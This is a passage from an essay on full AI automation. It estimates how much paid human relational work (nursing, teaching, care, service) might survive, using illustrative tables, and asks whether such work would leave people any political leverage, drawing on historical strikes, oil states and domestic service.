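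Other surveys show how much the answer depends on the question. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. So 95% wanted a human involved, but the pollsters didn't mention price, and one doctor could check many scans a day if AI did most of the work.

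In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 31.8% of responses about mental health and emotional support rejected all use of AI, compared with 18.7% for personal finance and 18.3% for creative work. Few people hire an accountant for human contact, so the answers about finance probably reflect worries about trusting AI with money. People who refuse AI therefore don't necessarily want a person instead. Most participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so they may not be typical buyers.

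*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that workers favored automating 46.1% of the tasks they do, most often to free up time for more valuable work. A nurse may be delighted to hand over paperwork that no patient cares about, but we can't infer from that how much patients would pay for the nurse's company.

OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* combines a score for "human necessity" with AI's technical ability and how strongly demand responds to price. It is designed to identify which jobs AI may affect first, so it is a poor guide to the size of the niche under full automation.

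Economic models disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will shift toward markets for status, scarcity and proof of human origin as machines make everything else cheap. It also expects teaching and mentoring to earn a premium because people enjoy helping others learn. That enjoyment could keep many people teaching but could also lead them to accept lower pay.

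Fortune (2026) explains that in Restrepo's model, most human work survives because it isn't worth automating. Nearly everyone could therefore have a job while labor's share of income approached zero, so any estimate of the niche's size has to give jobs and income separately.

### An estimate to redo with other numbers

The pay that would survive in an occupation is

$$\text{surviving pay} = \text{jobs today} \times \text{surviving fraction} \times \text{pay per job}$$

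The surviving fraction is the part of today's demand for human work that would remain if a machine did the work equally well for less money. It depends on how many customers would still pay for a person, and for how much of the work. If half of all patients would pay for a human nurse, but only for half of the hours nurses now work, the surviving fraction is 25%.

Splitting the work up like this matters because people judge AI task by task. One academic in a study by Downes and colleagues was happy to have AI supply the key points for a lecture but not the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution".

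The fractions below are illustrative guesses. The low case assumes that most buyers behave like computer game buyers, among whom Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made products. The high case assumes that most people who say they want a human would pay for one.

| Occupation, United States | Jobs today | Median pay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
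| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | $94,000 | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | $35,000 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Elementary school teachers | 1.4 million | $62,000 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Childcare workers | 1.0 million | $32,000 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Waiters | 1.9 million | $34,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Total jobs | 12.0 million | | 1.0 million | 3.6 million | 8.0 million |
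| Total pay | $654 billion | | $49 billion | $189 billion | $428 billion |

The number of waiters comes from Ozimek, and the other job counts are rounded official figures. For nurses in the middle case, the calculation is 3.4 million × 25% × $94,000, or about $80 billion.

Nurses affect the total more than any other occupation here. Raising their surviving fraction from 25% to 60% adds $112 billion, which is more than teachers, childcare workers and waiters together earn in the middle case. If all 200,000 musicians and composers kept their jobs at $50,000 a year, they would add only $10 billion. Researchers estimating the size of the niche would therefore learn much more from studying what patients want from nurses than what audiences want from musicians.

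If these five occupations were typical of Imas's 50 million workers, the results for the whole relational sector would be:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving jobs | 4 million | 15 million | 33 million |
| Share of today's workers | 3% | 9% | 21% |
| Pay as a share of today's GDP (about $30 trillion) | 0.7% | 2.6% | 6% |

Even in the high case, pay is only about 6% of GDP, just above the 5% below which Trammell thinks a labor share would differ little from zero. If GDP grew tenfold while pay stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.6%. For it to stay at 6%, average pay in these jobs would have to rise from about $53,000 to $530,000. That could happen if people came to have nearly enough of everything machines make.

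Demand could also grow beyond today's level, which would raise the surviving fraction above 100%. Parents who became much richer might want one teacher for every five children instead of one for every twenty. Imas expects this kind of growth, but the estimate leaves it out.

### An hour of attention takes an hour of someone's life

Human time eventually limits the growth of personal service, since people on average can receive only as many hours of attention as they give. Everyone could have a full-time job looking after someone else, however capable machines became. But total hours of service could then grow only if people worked longer or the population grew, while machine output could keep growing.

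Working for one another also doesn't give people a claim on what the machines produce. Suppose a singing teacher and a masseur own no machines, and each pays the other $1,000 a week. Both are fully employed. If they double their prices, both incomes double, but neither can afford more machine-made food, because all their money goes to each other.

Patel raised a similar problem in the conversation with Imas and Trammell. People who serve one another will also want machine-made goods, so some of their money will flow to the machine economy. Machines have no use for human services such as a barista's, so the money comes back only if the machines' owners hire people, or if workers receive it as dividends or government payments.

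Without such payments, and leaving savings aside, workers as a group can buy only as much from the owners as the owners buy from them. If the owners spend $10 million a year on human services, the workers can spend $10 million a year on machine-made goods, no matter how many hours they work for one another. That might still buy a comfortable life if the goods were cheap enough. But the workers would not be catching up with the owners, whose machines could keep multiplying.

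The owners' time is limited too. Suppose the richest 1% of American adults, about 2.7 million people, were the only customers. If each had one attendant for all 16 waking hours a day, they would create about 8 million full-time jobs. To employ all 160 million of today's workers, each owner would need about 20 attendants at every waking moment. Cooks, gardeners and furniture makers could work without the owner present, but a small group of customers would still struggle to employ a whole country.

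### If only the owners can buy

The estimate for the five occupations depends on today's customers still having money. An invented town of 100 people shows how much that matters. One person owns all the machines, which bring in $10 million a year, and the other 99 own nothing. Everyone spends 30% of their income on human services, but the owner has time for at most $200,000 worth. A full-time job pays $50,000.

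| Who receives the $10 million | Spending on human work | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | $0.29 million | 6 |
| Half to the owner, half to the other 99 | $2.43 million | 49 |
| Everyone, in equal shares | $4.29 million | 86 |

In the first row, the owner's $200,000 pays for four jobs. Those workers spend 30% of their wages on other people's services, the next workers do the same, and total spending on human services comes to $286,000. Sharing the machines' income equally creates about 15 times as much paid work, even though people's taste for human service is unchanged.

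This result depends on the owner's limit. If the owner spent 30% of any income on people, perhaps by keeping a huge staff for show, all three rows would have 86 jobs. Redistribution therefore raises demand for human work only if the rich spend a smaller fraction of their income on it than everyone else.

Current evidence on how large the niche could be is mixed. Richer households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods, but the very richest people keep most of their wealth invested. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but leaves most of his fortune in Meta shares.

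A more extreme worry is that demand for everything would collapse, including machine-made goods. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who eat only fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner is full after 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 units, though its machines could produce 10,000.

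Imas also works through an example with a simple model of spending:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\text{baseline spending}}{1 - \text{fraction of extra income that people spend}}$$

Baseline spending is what people would spend regardless of income. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. When workers receive 60% of all income, people on average spend 62% of extra income. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. If workers' share then falls to 5%, average spending from extra income drops to 23.5%. Lower prices raise baseline spending to 40, but output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

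Redistribution could prevent this fall. If the government taxed owners and paid the money to people who spend as workers do, output would return to 100 once wages and these payments together made up about 57% of all income. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund that would give everyone a stake in the growing income from capital, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does on a small scale.

Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely, because it would require owners to run out of wants and also stop investing, and governments to do nothing as the economy shrank. In the conversation with Patel, all three speakers found it implausible that a society with such capable AI would stop building data centers.

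But investment would protect only output, not demand for human work. Under full automation, machines would build the data centers, so an owner's investment of $9 million a year would keep the economy growing without employing anyone. The other 99 people in the invented town would still have only six jobs among them.

How much a government could redistribute depends on how much wealth automation creates. If a machine costing $95,000 a year replaces a worker earning $100,000, the saving is only $5,000, far too little to replace the lost wage. Patel asked whether AI might put many people out of work before it produced enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this could happen, but only in a narrow range of cases, because technology able to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

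## Whether such work would give people power

A government could keep paid human work going by taxing the machines' owners and giving the money to citizens, who would hire one another. Whether it kept up these payments for decades would depend partly on what citizens could do if it stopped. In the past, their options included refusing to work.

### What people could withhold

Rulers and employers have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of modern politics to this need. Governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers, and they had a reason to extend political rights when they wanted willing soldiers. Even dictators depend on police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

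Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give an example from ancient warfare in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies. Once rulers needed massed infantry, power spread more widely and inequality fell.

People gain power from being needed only when they can also safely refuse to work. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers for almost everything, but used violence to stop them from withholding their labor.

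*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes how such threats can lead to lasting rights. In its model, a rich elite shares just enough to prevent a revolt. The elite may break its promises once the threat passes, so people hold out for something harder to take back, such as the vote or a welfare state. The paper cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution rose. In the 1880s, Bismarck gave German workers social insurance while banning the socialist party he was competing with for their support.

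These rights have outlasted the threats that produced them. Nobody knows how long they would last if people could never make such a threat again.

### Rich, creative and marginal

People could lose this leverage without becoming poor, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and advise them on which to pass, and AI would do most of the policing. Human culture might flourish more than ever while having less and less effect on society's direction.

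They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work, reach wider audiences online, and have stronger ties with other tribes. Yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

The comparison is imperfect, since settlers took Indigenous land by force rather than simply outcompeting its owners. But it suggests that a lively market for a people's art gives them little control over their future. Where Indigenous nations have regained some power, they have often relied on the law rather than on demand for their art. In 1974, for example, a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the salmon catch from their traditional fishing grounds.

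*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A niche for human work that gave people no direct power could therefore still be valuable if it preserved skills and organizations they could later use to regain some power.

### Governments that live off machines

Drago and Laine reply to the argument from human demand. They accept that most parents will want a human teacher, but doubt that anyone with power will have a reason to fund the schools. If educating a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime taxes by $250,000, the government gains $100,000. If she will never have a taxable job, it loses $150,000.

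Parents could still pay the teacher themselves, but only if they had an income that didn't depend on the same government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over people, who used to have that leverage over the state.

Drago and Laine compare such governments to rentier states, which live mainly off a resource such as oil. Many of these states neglect their citizens, but not all do. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and an autocrat ruled each country. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, according to figures quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*.

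*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. But its broader point, that governments should pass such taxes while they still depend on their people, does not rely on that claim.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity largely to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and use drones against it. A ruler who had made concessions could also withdraw them.

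Norway did better without a revolt. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and voters can remove the government that manages it. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI follows the same pattern, the strength of a country's institutions before AI will matter more than how many of its people work as teachers or musicians.

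Oil states have also needed workers to get the oil out. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within weeks, which helped bring down the Shah. Under full automation, no strike could do the same to a government that relied on AI for its income.

### If the musicians stopped playing

A strike's power depends on how much other activity it stops. In the invented town whose machines bring in $10 million a year, if ten irreplaceable people ran the power station and went on strike, the machines would stop and the town would lose about $27,000 a day. If ten musicians who earn $50,000 each went on strike instead, the machines would keep running. Their audience would miss the concerts but keep the roughly $1,400 a day it spends on them.

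Even a very large labor share would not give people much power. In Trammell's example, where 99% of spending goes to human work, a strike by every human worker would reduce buyers' satisfaction by only about 6%, and buyers would still have food, heating and an army.

Two strikes from the last century show the difference. In May 1974, opponents of a new power-sharing government in Northern Ireland called a general strike. Workers cut the electricity supply, which threatened factories, hospitals and sewage pumps at once, and the government fell after two weeks. The effect of the workers' action is hard to isolate because armed groups also blocked roads and killed dozens of people.

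American musicians stopped recording for the major record companies in August 1942 and held out against the largest of them for more than two years, even after President Roosevelt asked them to end the strike. The companies reissued old recordings and made new ones with singers and vocal groups, and listeners could still hear live bands on the radio. The musicians eventually won royalties, but they could not have brought down a government by refusing to record.

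When customers insist on a person, an employer can't replace strikers with machines, but it can still hire other people. When American football players struck in 1987, the league canceled one week of games and then fielded replacements. The players returned within a month without the freedom to change teams that they had demanded, and won it several years later by going to court. Full automation would leave many people looking for work, so only performers whom audiences wanted by name would be hard to replace.

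### Nurses and teachers on strike

Nurses seem to have far more leverage than musicians. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, found that nurses' strikes in New York State raised deaths in the affected hospitals by 18.3%. NBER's *Evidence on the Effects of Nurses' Strikes* (2010), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper with a slightly higher estimate, estimates about 138 extra deaths among 38,228 patients. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't.

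Those patients died because they did not get adequate nursing. Under full automation, machines would provide the skilled care, and people would hire nurses for their company. A strike would then leave patients lonely and perhaps frightened, but very few would probably die. Nurses could lose most of their leverage even if patients valued their presence as much as ever.

A carers' strike also hurts the people who need care more than the people who own the machines. *The right to strike* (2023), from the UN's labor agency, the ILO, notes that strikes in public services inevitably affect third parties, who sometimes feel they are the victims. The owner of a data center would hardly notice if a care home had no staff, unless a relative lived there.

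Teacher strikes are the best evidence that workers can win without shutting down the economy. *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity* (Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, 2026) covers 745 American teacher strikes between 2007 and 2024. Five years after a strike, teachers' pay and benefits were on average 6% higher than they would otherwise have been, a gain of $7,629 a year. Classes were also slightly smaller. Most strikes were short, most commonly a single day.

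A day without lessons does little damage, and the typical strike had no sizable effect on test scores. Lyon and colleagues argue that teachers' strikes work partly by sending a message to voters and politicians. Higher school revenue paid for the teachers' raises, rather than cuts elsewhere in the schools' budgets. American strikes in general, by contrast, have not raised real wages on average since 1981, when President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers, according to research that Lyon and colleagues cite.

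So teachers' leverage depends heavily on elections and public sympathy, which could survive automation. But teachers would lose some of their leverage, because a closed school keeps parents from their jobs today, and parents without jobs could look after their own children.

The law can't make up for a lack of leverage. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 treaty protects the right to strike, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Governments may still restrict strikes that endanger life. ILO's *Freedom of Association* lists hospitals, electricity and water among the services where they may do so, but not schools, hotels, broadcasting or amusement parks. Ports and oil are also missing, so the list is only a rough guide to which strikes hurt most. Still, it implies the public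 could safely wait for much of what the relational sector provides.

### Servants and court musicians

Domestic service shows that an occupation can employ a great many people, in daily contact with the rich, and still have little political weight. In 1891 about 1.4 million women worked as indoor servants in England and Wales, roughly a third of all women with paid jobs. Families needed servants to carry coal and scrub floors, but they also wanted them for show, and paid tall footmen more than short ones.

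Most servants worked alone or with one or two others, so they had little chance to organize. The women could not vote in national elections, and the law also denied the vote to most men who lived in their employer's house. In the United States, the 1935 law that protects workers' right to form unions still leaves out people who work in private homes.

By 1951 only about 1% of British households had a live-in servant. Gas, electricity and smaller houses had reduced the work, and higher taxes had made servants harder to afford. Young women had also found jobs in factories, shops and offices, where they had free evenings and were not on call. Servants had improved their position mainly by leaving, because employers who wanted to keep them had to offer better conditions. Under full automation, servants might have no other jobs to go to.

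Court musicians had more prestige but were just as dependent. Joseph Haydn's 1761 contract with the Esterházy family required him to wear a uniform and ask each day whether the prince wanted music. In 1772, when the prince had kept his musicians away from their families for too long, Haydn wrote a symphony in which the players stop one by one and leave. The prince understood and let them go home. But after he died in 1790, his heir, who cared less for music, dismissed most of the orchestra.

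A few people have gained influence by being close to a ruler. The painter Peter Paul Rubens negotiated between Spain and England, and the courtier who attended Henry VIII on the toilet became one of the most powerful men at court. Full automation could create more of these favorites, but a ruler can listen to only a limited number of people.

### What paid human work would still preserve

Such work still benefits the people who do it. A music teacher with 20 paying pupils has an income that no single employer or official controls. She also keeps up a skill, meets other teachers and knows that people value what she does.

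Many people want more than money from their work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay or less, but a fifth would stay even if they were guaranteed 120% of their pay to leave. Only about a quarter valued their work mainly for the money. But self-respect doesn't depend entirely on being paid. Of those who valued their work for its own sake, 57% would volunteer or care for others if they had an income without a job.

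People who organize can gain political power, as Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, did when they boycotted the city's segregated buses in 1955 and 1956. Many of the boycotters were maids and cooks who had little power over the families they worked for, but Black passengers made up about three quarters of the bus company's customers. Churches raised money and organized car pools, and people walked to work for more than a year. The boycott ended after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation on the buses.

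The boycotters' wages helped them hold out, and a niche for human work could provide wages too. But their churches did not depend on anyone's job, and the boycotters finally won through a court ruling. A boycott would also be much weaker if customers like them accounted for only a tiny part of a company's sales.

Carers and teachers influence society more slowly, through the children they bring up. A generation whose teachers taught it to question authority might defend its rights better than one that learned mainly from a company's AI. This influence depends on people continuing to do the work, though parents could do some of it unpaid. It also depends on who decides what teachers may say, and a government that pays for the schools can write the curriculum. AI might also shape children's beliefs more effectively than their teachers.

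Celebrities and clergy can move opinion faster. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. Such fame comes directly from people's interest in other people, so it might survive full automation. But Winfrey's endorsement mattered because her viewers could vote. In a country without real elections, the government may take a celebrity who annoys it off television.

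The strongest reason to doubt that people need economic leverage is that they can vote. Retired people cannot strike, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to control the combined power of AI and large technology companies, and says democratic oversight does nothing to reverse economic inequality. The claim about inequality goes too far, since taxes and benefits substantially reduce income inequality in rich democracies.

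Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, however, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and who could strike if the government stopped holding elections. If nobody had that leverage, voters would depend on officials and soldiers to respect election results. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and human judges can rule against the government that appointed them.

A country could therefore protect its citizens' power better by keeping people in a few thousand such posts than by preserving millions of jobs for waiters and musicians. It would have to require this by law, because a government gains nothing from soldiers who might disobey it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to work against such laws, since a country that relied on human soldiers could lose a war to one that did not.
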